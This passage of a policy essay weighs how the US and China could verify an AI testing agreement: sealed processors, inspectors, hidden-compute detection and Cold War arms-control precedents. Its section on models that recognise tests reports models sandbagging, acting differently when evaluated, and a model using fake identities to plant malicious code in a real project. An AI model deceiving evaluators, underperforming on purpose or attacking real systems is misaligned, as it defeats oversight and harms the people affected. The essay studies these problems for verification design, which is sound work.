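Some processors have a sealed area that could hide the model and the questions from both sides. The processor encrypts whatever is in this area, so even the computer's owner can't read it. It can also sign a statement of which software is running there, and someone elsewhere can check the signature against the manufacturer's records. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the strength of this evidence depends partly on trust in the manufacturer.

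*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a working prototype. The parties first agree on the testing program. The laboratory then sends its encrypted model into the sealed area, and the tester sends in encrypted questions. The program runs the test and releases one overall score, with a signed statement that ties the score to the hashes of the model and the test. The same technique can later prove to users that their answers come from the tested model.

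The prototype used a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which the researchers compressed to fit. The compressed model got 51.4 percent right on a test of general knowledge and the uncompressed version 58.9 percent, so the compression changed what the researchers were measuring. The prototype produced about two tokens (short pieces of text) per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary AI chip, at almost 22 times the cost. The researchers expect secure AI chips to reduce that to as little as five times. Even then, going from 500 short prompts per test to a frontier model attacking a network of 20 machines would take much more engineering.

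For the United States and China, the hardware's manufacturer is a bigger obstacle than the cost. The prototype relied on Amazon's hardware. Chinese officials, whose government has announced a backdoor in Claude, are unlikely to trust an American processor to confirm that the test was fair, and American officials would feel the same about a Chinese processor. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the test on several makers' hardware, so that each side can choose which signature to believe. But every extra machine holds the model and the questions, and a flaw in any of them could leak both.

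The sealed areas may also be too easy to break into. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that Nvidia had not designed its version to resist advanced physical attacks, and that nobody had tested AI chips enough to rely on them against a determined state. They thought solving the problem might take several years if existing chips had flaws that could not be repaired.

Testing at a neutral site would rely less on any one chip. Both governments would inspect and jointly guard a small data centre, and the laboratory would bring its model there. Baker and colleagues describe a cluster that takes in a lot of information but releases very little, such as whether the model passed. Such a site would suit tests that require people to retrain the model or examine its internals, because these tests are hard to specify in advance for a sealed processor. The checker would still have to confirm that the laboratory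 had brought the right model.

Baker and colleagues list these shared clusters among the things still to be built. Other researchers are trying to avoid the need for hardware that both sides trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) focuses on the data that pass between a data centre's clusters and the outside world, rather than on individual chips.

The law may block a neutral site before the technology does. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, cautions that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems could be the first obstacles. In June the US government told Anthropic to keep Mythos away from all foreigners, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Sending the model's weights to a site that Chinese officials help guard would require reversing that policy.

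### Inspectors inside the laboratory

The least technical method is to send an inspector, who could sit beside the laboratory's staff during the test, check which model they load, and see whether they stop early or discard a bad run. Scher and Thiergart emphasise that physical access can often make up for missing technology. They also note that an inspector with enough access to be sure about the model may learn how to build it. One remedy they mention is for inspectors who need to see code to live on site, with limited communication with their own country.

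Anthropic has begun to host embedded evaluators, but it chose to admit them and can expect them to keep its secrets. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit, which show how much more a distrustful government would need. Their cost estimates are very uncertain, and the later dates assumed that large investments would begin soon after January 2026.

| Audit level | What the auditors do | What they could miss | Rough cost | Expected to be ready |
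|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Test one system for a few weeks, mostly from outside | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already in use |
| Moderate | Spend months repeating sampled tests, reading records and interviewing staff | Undisclosed models and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| High | Monitor the company for years, with full access to its models | Tampering with the monitoring equipment or hardware | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
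| Very high | Add surprise inspections, several independent teams and destructive tests of sample chips | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Only the very high level is meant for an opponent with a state's resources, and Brundage and colleagues mention US-China agreements as a possible use for it. They write that a very sceptical party would not rely on even the high level when the stakes are great. The US and Chinese governments are both that sceptical, so the audits companies can buy today would not satisfy either.

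Interviews and whistleblower protections are simpler and could begin sooner. Faking a large test involves engineers, managers and whoever prepares the report, and any of them might talk. Baker and colleagues consider such programmes ready to use but can't say how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. An engineer who exposed a faked test to a foreign government would also run a serious risk in either country.

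Inspectors can lose access even when they and the developer are on good terms. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real software project. Anthropic then paused some outside hacking tests. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that it also withheld the next version, Mythos 5.1, from the institute before release. Anthropic had reason to be careful after the accident, but an agreement that depended on inspectors would need a rule for what happens after one.

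### Models that recognise the test

Even a genuine score can be misleading, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96 percent of test cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A model can consider whether it is being tested and still behave as it would anywhere else. Anthropic has a stricter measure, which uses readings from inside the model to judge whether recognising a test influenced a real choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that Mythos 5.2 scored high on this measure in 43 percent of Anthropic's audit transcripts, up from 36 percent for the earlier Opus 5.5. cheema complains that the company gives little or no indication of how much the behaviour changed,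 or whether it got better or worse, so the figure does not mean that 43 percent of the results were false.

Models may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. According to Kumari's summary of Anthropic's 2026 risk report in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, a model might do this because a human told it to or by its own choice. It could, for example, be trying to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces.

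Sandbagging makes low scores less trustworthy than high ones. A model that breaks into a simulated bank's computer system has shown that it can, but one that fails may have been unable or unwilling. Low scores are also almost the only evidence that a promise not to release dangerous models is being kept. In tests of behaviour, a perfect record is similarly hard to trust, because the model may behave well only when it suspects it is being watched.

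Honest governments would have this problem too. Suppose a Chinese laboratory tests an agent 1,000 times and it never attacks anything outside the exercise. American checkers confirm the hash, re-run a sample of the tests and get the same results. After its release, the agent sees no signs of a test and breaks into an American company. Washington would probably suspect fraud. The laboratory could not prove its honesty by repeating the test, because the agent would recognise the test and behave well again.

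Models also make the opposite mistake of assuming, without good reason, that a situation is simulated. In the British incident, Mythos 5 used false identities to try to get its malicious code approved, and a person on the project rejected it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned from poor evidence that its human targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Under an agreement, a laboratory therefore shouldn't be able to dismiss a bad result by saying the model knew it was only a test.

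Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). eWeek reports that Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30 percent of simulated runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80 percent for an earlier Mythos model. The two organisations are on good terms and have studied the same incident closely. American and Chinese officials would have less information and more reason to choose the explanation that suited them.

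More realistic tests would help, though Anthropic does not expect them to be enough. Testers can also look inside the model for signs that it recognizes a test, or retrain a copy to bring out abilities it may be hiding. Both methods require very deep access to the model, which rivals are least willing to give. Scher and Thiergart add that it may be impossible to prove that testers have found everything a sufficiently advanced model can do. For now, an agreement would be safer if it relied on what laboratories do, such as running named tests and keeping the records, and didn't treat a good score as proof that a model is safe.

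### What nuclear inspectors can measure

Nuclear inspectors have an advantage over AI testers because a warhead can't behave differently during an inspection. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives an example from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons each emitted, because the two missiles carried their warheads differently.

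Both sides could agree beforehand on what reading a banned missile would give, and trained inspectors from either country would get the same answer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists the kinds of physical evidence that the International Atomic Energy Agency combines: records of nuclear material, site visits, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images. A state that falsified its records would also have to hide or explain any traces of nuclear material in the dust.

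Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent measurement that could reveal a harmful outcome before it happens. Researchers are learning to read what goes on inside a model, but experts would not all accept their findings as conclusive. The argument is more persuasive about a model's behaviour than about its identity. A hash is as objective as a neutron count, provided both sides trust the machine that calculates it. Inspectors may therefore eventually be able to prove which model they tested, but they would still have no agreed physical standard for deciding that it was safe.

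Inspectors can also check the physical parts of AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates data centre visits as possible now, although they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. An inspector can count the chips in a building and confirm that a test took place there, but can't tell from the chips alone whether they run a harmless translation model or one that hacks into banks.

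Biological weapons may be a closer comparison than nuclear ones. Fujimoto and Benz explain that the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system despite decades of negotiation. Many companies and governments do the research, the ability to do it has spread widely, and most of it has peaceful uses. They expect military AI to be even harder to check, because software is intangible and changes quickly. The convention has still stayed in force since 1975, so states sometimes accept an agreement they can't verify. They have also accused each other of breaking it, and they have no agreed way to settle those accusations.

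## Detecting systems kept outside the agreement

Even a perfect check of every model on a government's list shows nothing about models missing from it. Similarly, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s partly because it relied heavily on inspecting individual facilities, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026). The agency later began to consider everything it could learn about a country's nuclear abilities.

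The IAEA checks whether a country's declaration is complete as well as correct, and Baker and colleagues apply the same distinction to AI. A declaration can be incomplete because a government hides a data centre or because a company runs a secret job in a known one. To rule out both, verifiers have to account for nearly all the large-scale AI computing in the country, since any large unexplained block might be used to train an undeclared model.

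A military exclusion makes detection harder because it permits some undeclared work. Suppose American satellites find an undeclared data centre in western China, and the Chinese government replies that it belongs to the People's Liberation Army and so falls outside the agreement. The reply may be true, but the Americans cannot confirm it without going inside, because a military data centre would look much the same from outside as one hiding work that the agreement covers.

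The two governments could reduce the problem by listing their exempt sites without disclosing the work done there. Any unlisted site would then be a violation, whatever its purpose. Each government could also use the other's list to choose bombing targets. Baker and colleagues point out, however, that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were despite a similar risk.

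### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of evidence for checking AI work that uses thousands of chips for months. If fully developed, each layer could be enough to verify an agreement on its own, so a cheater would have to defeat every layer in use. The table shows what each layer would require at a military site.

| Layer | How it could reveal undeclared work | Access to a military site |
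|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep signed records of their work, or refuse to run prohibited jobs | Needed to check chips for tampering, unless the chips are truly tamper-proof |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data that chips exchange and compare it with the declared jobs | Needed to install and inspect the devices |
| Power meters and other sensors | Energy use or other readings do not fit the declared jobs | Needed to install and inspect the sensors |
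| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report a hidden project | Not needed, but military staff must be able to reach the checkers |
| Interviews | Employees reveal a project by mistake or contradict each other | Not needed, but the army must make its staff available |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Not needed, and the other side need not cooperate |

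The technical layers mostly depend on equipment that somebody has to install or inspect, and an army has good reasons to refuse. Even a power meter could show a rival that a command's computers were unusually busy, perhaps because it was planning an operation. Tamper-proof chips that block prohibited work would make some visits unnecessary, but the army would have to buy chips that might stop working because of a dispute with its main rival.

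A power meter would not show conclusively whether an operator was doing secret computing. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines how much an operator could hide behind a declared job when the inspector can see only the power use and the numerical precision of the declared work. The operator can choose the number format and data for the secret work, and the inspector can't identify either from the meter. The inspector can narrow the range of possible hidden computing with further checks or by assuming what kind of work a cheat would do, but a clever cheat might choose a different kind.

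As with faked tests, the human layers work best when many people know the secret. Baker and colleagues count 287 listed contributors to GPT-4, excluding Microsoft's staff, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. A hidden data centre also needs builders, electricians and suppliers. However, an army can select a small group and watch its members closely, and AI may reduce the number of engineers it needs. Under the military exclusion, an officer who revealed an exempt programme would be exposing a lawful secret, and no government is likely to promise to protect that officer.

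National intelligence is the most likely way for either government to learn anything about the other's military AI. Intelligence gathering already exists, and an agreement could make it slightly easier. Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that arms control treaties from SALT I to New START expressly allowed each side to watch the other with its own technical means, such as satellites, and prohibited interference. An AI agreement could include the same provision with little downside.

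A right to enter military sites would be more ambitious. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse. Scher reports that no country has ever demanded such an inspection. The United States and China would probably be even more cautious about demanding entry to each other's bases, because the other could demand the same in return.

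### Following the chips

A government can hide a building more easily than it can secretly obtain tens of thousands of advanced chips. Baker and colleagues suggest tracking chips from manufacture to destruction by checking the owners and locations of random samples. This is practical because few factories can make such chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that fewer than two dozen plants in total made chips more advanced than the 14-nanometre generation in 2023.

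A server at a known location can check roughly where an installed chip is by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most about 2,000 kilometres, so the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the server and can't be in Shenzhen. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective and estimate that a suitable network of servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

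A slow reply proves much less than a fast one. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) explains that a chip's owner can delay the signal but cannot make it travel faster than physics allows. The owner can also cut the power or refuse to run the check. Avellar and Grunewald add that an adversary could use very fast private connections to make a chip appear to be somewhere else, or take control of the servers that send the messages.

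The United States developed location checks for AI chips to catch smugglers. The Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved unanimously in March 2026, would require them for exported chips. *5G CATS* (2026) points out that most existing schemes only report that a chip is in the wrong place and leave enforcement to someone else. Its own design builds enforcement into the hardware.

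Chip smuggling is easier to detect than violations of a testing agreement that exempts the military. If a chip licensed for Malaysia turns up in China, its location is enough to show a violation. A testing agreement would allow chips in both countries, so finding one in Chengdu would not show a violation. Military networks are also often cut off from the internet, and a chip on such a network could not respond to a remote check. A chip that did not respond might be on an exempt base, in a warehouse or in a secret laboratory.

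A dishonest owner can also deceive visiting inspectors. In a 2026 indictment, American prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme used dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers to replace equipment that had already left. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that the equipment works.

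They also propose choosing serial numbers at random and giving the owners a day or two to deliver those chips to an American embassy. A US-China agreement could use a neutral depot instead. An army could prove that it still had its listed chips without letting anyone onto a base, which makes this one of the few checks it might accept. The check would not show how the chips had been used.

To detect systems kept outside the agreement, Avellar and Grunewald suggest comparing a customer's stated purpose with its line of business and auditing how much computing a cloud company supplies to each customer. They rate the effectiveness of the first method as low and the second as medium. If a small weather company rented 20,000 chips, an auditor would have reason to ask questions. But if the company were working for the army, the agreement might exempt the work, in which case the auditor would have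 to stop.

### How large a hidden site could be

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how small a data centre can be before outsiders are likely to miss it. They measure size in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used to train AI. A site with about 10,000 H100 equivalents draws roughly 10 megawatts and, if nobody has tried to hide it, is still mostly detectable, mainly by satellite. Below that size, detection quickly becomes much harder.

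The main clue is the cooling equipment. Ten thousand chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but they need a large cooling plant that is rare on a building that size. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a supermarket or hospital. One hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10,000 figure rests on a single piece of open research, a program that searches satellite images for data centres. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed the four smaller ones. This result does not rule out detecting smaller sites, since intelligence agencies may well do better with secret methods.

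Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although hiding 100,000 at one site would be difficult. They cite records from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for a hundred hidden sites of 10,000 chips, though there are probably ordinary explanations for most of the missing chips.

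In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) judge that a hidden AI cluster is more likely to be underground or in a disguised factory than on the seabed. They considered a seabed cluster of 100,000 chips. Power and cooling would be manageable, but repairs would not. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, and technicians cannot easily replace a cable inside a sealed capsule underwater. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, so rivals could also watch them for unusual movements.

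### A worked example

Suppose a government trains a model from scratch on 10,000 hidden chips. Each chip can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, which is close to an H100's top speed at a common precision. The chips achieve 40 percent of that speed in practice because they spend time waiting for data and for each other. Together they perform

10,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 = 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second.

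A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, would take about 290 days on 10,000 chips, 29 days on 100,000 chips, and almost eight years on 1,000 chips.

The other side would therefore have most of a year to detect a secret run of this size through satellites and informants. The government could split the work among ten sites of 1,000 chips each, and each site would be much harder to detect. How much this slowed the training would depend on the connections between the sites, but Baker and colleagues note that developers are getting better at training across several sites.

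The army might not need to train from scratch at all. It could take an open-weight model and train it further on military reports. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) and each token of text. If the model uses 100 billion parameters at a time and the army has 10 billion tokens of reports, the job takes

6 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 10<sup>10</sup> = 6 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations.

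At the same efficiency, 100 chips could finish it in under two days. They would fit in one container on a base that already had hundreds of computers, so outsiders would have almost no chance of noticing them. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, even the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's very strict draft agreement starts monitoring training jobs only at 10<sup>22</sup> operations. The agreement would still cover the 100 chips, because it monitors clusters of 16 or more H100s, but inspectors would first have to know the chips existed.

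Research can be just as hard to detect. Scher cites a finding that developers could have produced about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100s. He knows of no technique that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Most such methods still need larger tests before a laboratory can rely on them, and those tests are easier to detect.

### How long a rival has to respond

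A government may discover a secret project too late to do anything about it. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates how much time it would have if the two leading AI powers agreed to pause development. In the main example, one country starts six months behind. Both countries stop making their models more capable but continue to install chips, and their computing power doubles every six months.

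If the lagging country then secretly resumes work, it needs 12 months to catch up. This is longer than its original lag because at first it learns mostly by copying the leader's existing methods, and it has less left to copy as the gap closes. If it waits a year before cheating, it needs only 8.6 months because it has more chips, and if it waits two years, it needs 5.7 months. The visible gap between the two countries' models is still the same after two years, but the leader has less than half as much time to notice and respond.

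Gan then asks how much monitoring would discourage a government from cheating. The example gives each government 2.5 points if both keep the pause, 3.2 if it cheats and the other never responds, and 1 if both race openly. If the other side has a 32 percent chance of catching the cheating in time, cheating is worth about 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or 2.5 points, the same as keeping the pause. Deterrence in this model therefore requires much less than certain detection, but at that detection rate a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

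Each government gains only 1.5 points by pausing instead of racing, so neither will give up more than that for monitoring. Giving up 1.5 points is assumed to provide enough monitoring to reach a 32 percent chance of detection in 6.9 months. The pause stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, when the country behind could catch up in less than 6.9 months.

The 18.9-month limit depends heavily on the assumptions. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last for 31.8 months, and if it costs twice as much, the agreement cannot begin. The limit falls to 10.9 months if either the leader needs two months to restart its work or computing power doubles every three months. If the second country has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and the pause would fail immediately without cheaper monitoring.

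Gan chose the points to illustrate the method, since no evidence establishes how much governments value these outcomes, and does not present 18.9 months as a forecast. Gan also assumes that there are no false alarms and that overtaking the leader is a decisive advantage. Yet in the main example the leader would restart on schedule and still be first to build an AI better than the best human scientists. The result therefore only makes sense if a temporary lead is useful in itself, as it might be for a country planning a cyberattack.

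The figure does not apply to the US-China talks, because a testing agreement does not freeze anyone's progress. A laboratory that secretly skipped a test might save a few weeks, but its rivals would keep working, so it would have no stationary leader to overtake. Growing computing power also would not make the agreement collapse by a particular date.

Two parts of the argument do carry over. First, governments will pay for monitoring only while the agreement is worth more than the monitoring costs. Comparing tests is worth less than avoiding a dangerous race, so a modest testing agreement cannot justify an expensive inspection system. Inspecting military sites would also expose secrets, a drawback that Gan's model leaves out. Second, slow detection becomes less useful as computing power grows. If each chip became twice as fast, 5,000 chips could complete the 290-day run in the same time.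 Governments should therefore shorten any deadline for answering questions about a suspicious site each time they renew the agreement.

The model becomes more relevant if a failed test forces a laboratory to hold back an AI system. A six-month delay would be a small pause by one country. American officials would want to know whether a Chinese military laboratory was continuing in secret, and whether they could find out before the delay erased the American lead.

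### Which agreements can tolerate the blind spot

Secret models don't undermine an exchange of testing methods, because a method that works on one side's models works no matter how many secret models the other side has. An incident channel could also still work, although a government might hesitate to use it after an accident with a system it had never admitted to having.

A duty to test commercial models can work even if most hidden systems go undetected. A company cannot secretly offer a chatbot to millions of people, so a checker can compare the models on the market with the test reports. Baker and colleagues explain that when a rule only requires someone to run a particular computing job, the checker must confirm that the job ran but need not search the country for others. This comparison would miss a model that a company supplies only to an army. Auditors could best look for such a model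 in the company's own data centres, where they could account for the large training runs without entering a military base. They would still miss a model that a military laboratory trained itself.

This gap in detection would be much more serious for an agreement that made laboratories hold back dangerous models for months, unless either government could end the delay quickly when it suspected a secret project. It would be unacceptable in a pause, a limit on computing power or a ban on models above a certain capability. If such an agreement excluded military systems, either country could lawfully keep the advantage that both were supposed to give up. Even if it covered them, a country might still hide 10,000 chips for 290 days, and its rival could not rule that out without much better intelligence or access to its military sites.

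## Protecting the agreement from the wider rivalry

A testing agreement that neither government has violated can still end because of a quarrel over Taiwan, spying or chips. Some narrow arrangements between rivals have survived worse periods than the present one, while others have ended within months. These cases are few, and each had its own causes, so they are better for suggesting what to imitate than for predicting whether doing so will work.

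### Narrow deals during the Cold War

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev negotiated by letter while their forces were on alert. American officials needed about 12 hours to receive and decode one long letter from Khrushchev. The Soviet ambassador in Washington later recalled handing his coded telegrams to a messenger on a bicycle. In June 1963, the two governments agreed on a hotline that used a pair of teleprinters, so that neither leader could speak rashly or depend on a spoken interpretation.

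The hotline required little of either government. Neither had to give up weapons, reveal their locations, or believe the other's messages. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship off Egypt. Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why American aircraft were flying towards the ship, so that Soviet commanders would not think the United States was joining the war. According to War on the Rocks, the hotline eventually led to the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the two countries agreed to set up in 1987. In 2013 they extended the centres' work to cyber crises.

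The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 went further, because it restricted part of the arms race. Nuclear tests in the atmosphere had spread radioactive fallout around the world, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating since 1958 to stop all testing. Each side could detect the other's atmospheric tests from far away, partly by collecting radioactive dust outside the other's borders. Small underground explosions were much harder to identify, because the instruments of the time could not always distinguish them from earthquakes.

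The Americans and British wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors, which could have been underground nuclear tests. By early 1963 the United States had reduced its demand to seven inspections a year. Khrushchev, who suspected that the inspectors would come to spy, offered three. In July the negotiators gave up on banning underground tests, banned all other nuclear tests, and finished the text in under two weeks. The treaty doesn't provide for inspections, and it allows underground explosions as long as the radioactive debris stays inside the testing country.

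The treaty did little to slow the arms race, since both superpowers went on to carry out hundreds of tests underground. But it greatly reduced fallout. The dust was both the harm and the evidence of it, so the tests that hurt other countries most were also the ones that other countries could detect. (China never signed, and exploded its first bomb in the open air the following year.)

American and Soviet warships spent much of the 1960s harassing each other. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. In 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which requires ships to keep clear of the other side's formations and signal before manoeuvring near them. It also forbids practising attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. The Soviet negotiators wanted fixed minimum distances,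 but the US Navy refused. The agreement doesn't limit how many ships either navy has or where they sail, and both navies kept spying on each other.

Naval officers ran the agreement themselves. They passed complaints through their attachés and met each year to review incidents. They kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, when many other contacts stopped. The captains had their own reason to comply, since a collision could sink either ship.

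### Arrangements that failed

Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. China responded by suspending several military and law enforcement dialogues and talks on climate change, as Kimmel recounts. It also cancelled meetings under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, whose format Godek and Elmgren propose copying for AI incidents.

Beijing suspended climate talks with Washington over Taiwan, which has about as little to do with climate change as with AI testing, so a harmless subject is evidently no protection. It may even be a disadvantage. Beijing wanted to show displeasure without hurting itself, and the easiest way was to cancel something that Washington valued more than Beijing did. When American officials repeatedly say how much they want to talk about AI safety, they make those talks a more likely target for the next suspension.

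In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call his Chinese counterpart on the Defense Telephone Link, which exists for crises, but according to Kimmel the People's Liberation Army (PLA) did not connect the call. The Chinese defence ministry later said Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. The United States had also broken off contact by postponing Secretary of State Antony Blinken's visit to Beijing over the balloon.

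The 2015 pledge on cyber theft failed for a different reason. During Xi's state visit that year, the two governments promised not to "conduct or knowingly support" the hacking of trade secrets "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" to companies. The pledge did not cover spying for national security, so it had something like a military exclusion. An investigator who found Chinese hackers in an American engine maker's network would have had to prove that the Chinese government knew and that the designs were meant for a commercial airliner instead of a fighter. Kimmel calls the pledge short-lived and unenforceable, because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. American security companies reported fewer Chinese break-ins for a while, but by 2018 US officials were openly accusing China of violating the pledge.

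The Vienna Document had already failed at its main purpose before Russia stopped exchanging military information under it in 2023. In February 2022, Ukraine used it to ask Russia to explain the troops gathering at the border, and Russia did not answer. War on the Rocks points out that arrangements like this are unlikely to deter an attack, but a country's departure from expected behaviour can serve as a warning. Russia's silence was such a warning, although satellite pictures probably provided a better one.

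### Why some lasted

The arrangements that lasted gave each side something it would lose by leaving. The Soviet navy would have immediately put its own crews in danger by abandoning the Incidents at Sea Agreement, whereas China gave up very little, at least in the short term, by cancelling a climate meeting.

They also relied on facts each side could observe for itself, such as dust in the air or a gun turret pointing the wrong way, whereas the cyber pledge relied on what officials in Beijing knew and intended. Unlike the Vienna Document, they did not require a country to describe its own forces.

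Design doesn't fully explain whether a crisis line gets answered. The 1963 hotline and the Defense Telephone Link do much the same job, but Soviet leaders answered in 1967 and the Chinese military did not in 2023. A common explanation is that Chinese strategists think uncertainty makes American naval and air crews more careful near China's coast, so a dependable crisis line would mainly make it safer for the Americans to go there. If so, an AI incident channel has a somewhat better chance, because neither government gains from leaving the other unsure whether a runaway AI agent in the other's hospitals is an accident.

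The 1963 test ban is an imperfect precedent for an AI agreement that leaves out military systems. Its negotiators could leave out underground tests because those tests spread little fallout. Military AI systems are harder to leave out, because a military agent that escapes its network could do the same damage as a commercial one and would leave no physical debris for outsiders to detect. The closest equivalent to the test ban would be an agreement covering the models that outsiders can examine for themselves, which are those on public sale. Such an agreement is worth making, but unlike the 1963 treaty, it would not cover most of the harm.

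AI agreements also involve companies more than the Cold War agreements did. The captains who signalled to each other in the Mediterranean took orders from the governments that had signed, but OpenAI and DeepSeek do not take orders from governments in the same way. Both governments treat such companies as a competitor's assets to restrict as well as sources of risk to discuss. Washington and Beijing also use chips, rare earths, aircraft and tariffs to put economic pressure on each other. The United States and the Soviet Union traded very little, so they had few ways to do this.

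In one respect, an exchange of AI testing methods would withstand a suspension better than the naval talks. If Moscow had cancelled the annual talks in 1975, the protection they gave would have started to decay. Testers who have learned a good way to catch deceptive agents can keep using it during a suspension, although they would miss later improvements, and AI can change a lot in a year.

### Keeping chips off the agenda

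Sheehan, McGuire, and MacCarthy and Schonander all want export controls kept out of the safety talks, despite disagreeing about much else. McGuire wants tighter controls, but MacCarthy and Schonander quote him as saying that even an escalation would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety". They add the condition that Washington should not use the safety talks, as it uses export controls, to hold back Chinese models. Kimmel gives a more practical reason, which is that the two governments already discuss export controls in economic channels and should leave them there.

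Keeping safety testing separate from chip export controls protects the talks from a bad bargain. Suppose China offered to test every frontier model for biological risk if the United States allowed sales of a better Nvidia chip. American officials would have to judge whether the tests were worth the chip, and every later change in chip policy would give China a reason to stop testing. A new chip rule would not have this effect if each side tested for its own reasons.

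Keeping chips off the agenda favors the United States, however, because it can still tighten its controls while China loses a forum for objecting. Chinese diplomats used the 2024 talks in Geneva to complain about those controls, and they will probably want something in return for giving up that opportunity. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* describes a view among Chinese observers that Washington seeks guardrails when its technological lead is small and relies on pressure when its lead is large. Someone who holds that view will see a safety dialogue and a chip ban as parts of one policy, even if chips are off the agenda.

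Xiao Qian asks Washington only to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a round of talks, not to negotiate its controls. The United States would lose little by agreeing, since a rule worth having now is usually still worth having in three weeks. But if rounds were frequent, China could use the commitment to object to new rules on almost any date. A quiet period of a week or two around a scheduled technical session, with no promise about the content of later rules, would meet most of her concern.

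The rivalry can also complicate the participation of individual organisations. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence belongs to China's network of AI safety bodies, but it is also on the US Entity List, so Americans need a licence to supply it with controlled technology. Asia Society notes that this would make its participation awkward. An American tester might need legal advice before sharing an unpublished method with the academy's staff. The governments could solve this with a standing licence for an agreed list of safety material. They would need it in place before the first technical meeting, even if the meeting didn't cover chips.

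The two sides could also protect the agreement with a written rule that neither may use what it learns in the sessions as evidence for sanctions. Officials cannot forget what they have heard, and nobody could enforce the rule strictly. But the rule would still give a Chinese laboratory an answer when its lawyers asked why it should explain its test results to a government that might blacklist it.

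### A safety channel inside the trade talks

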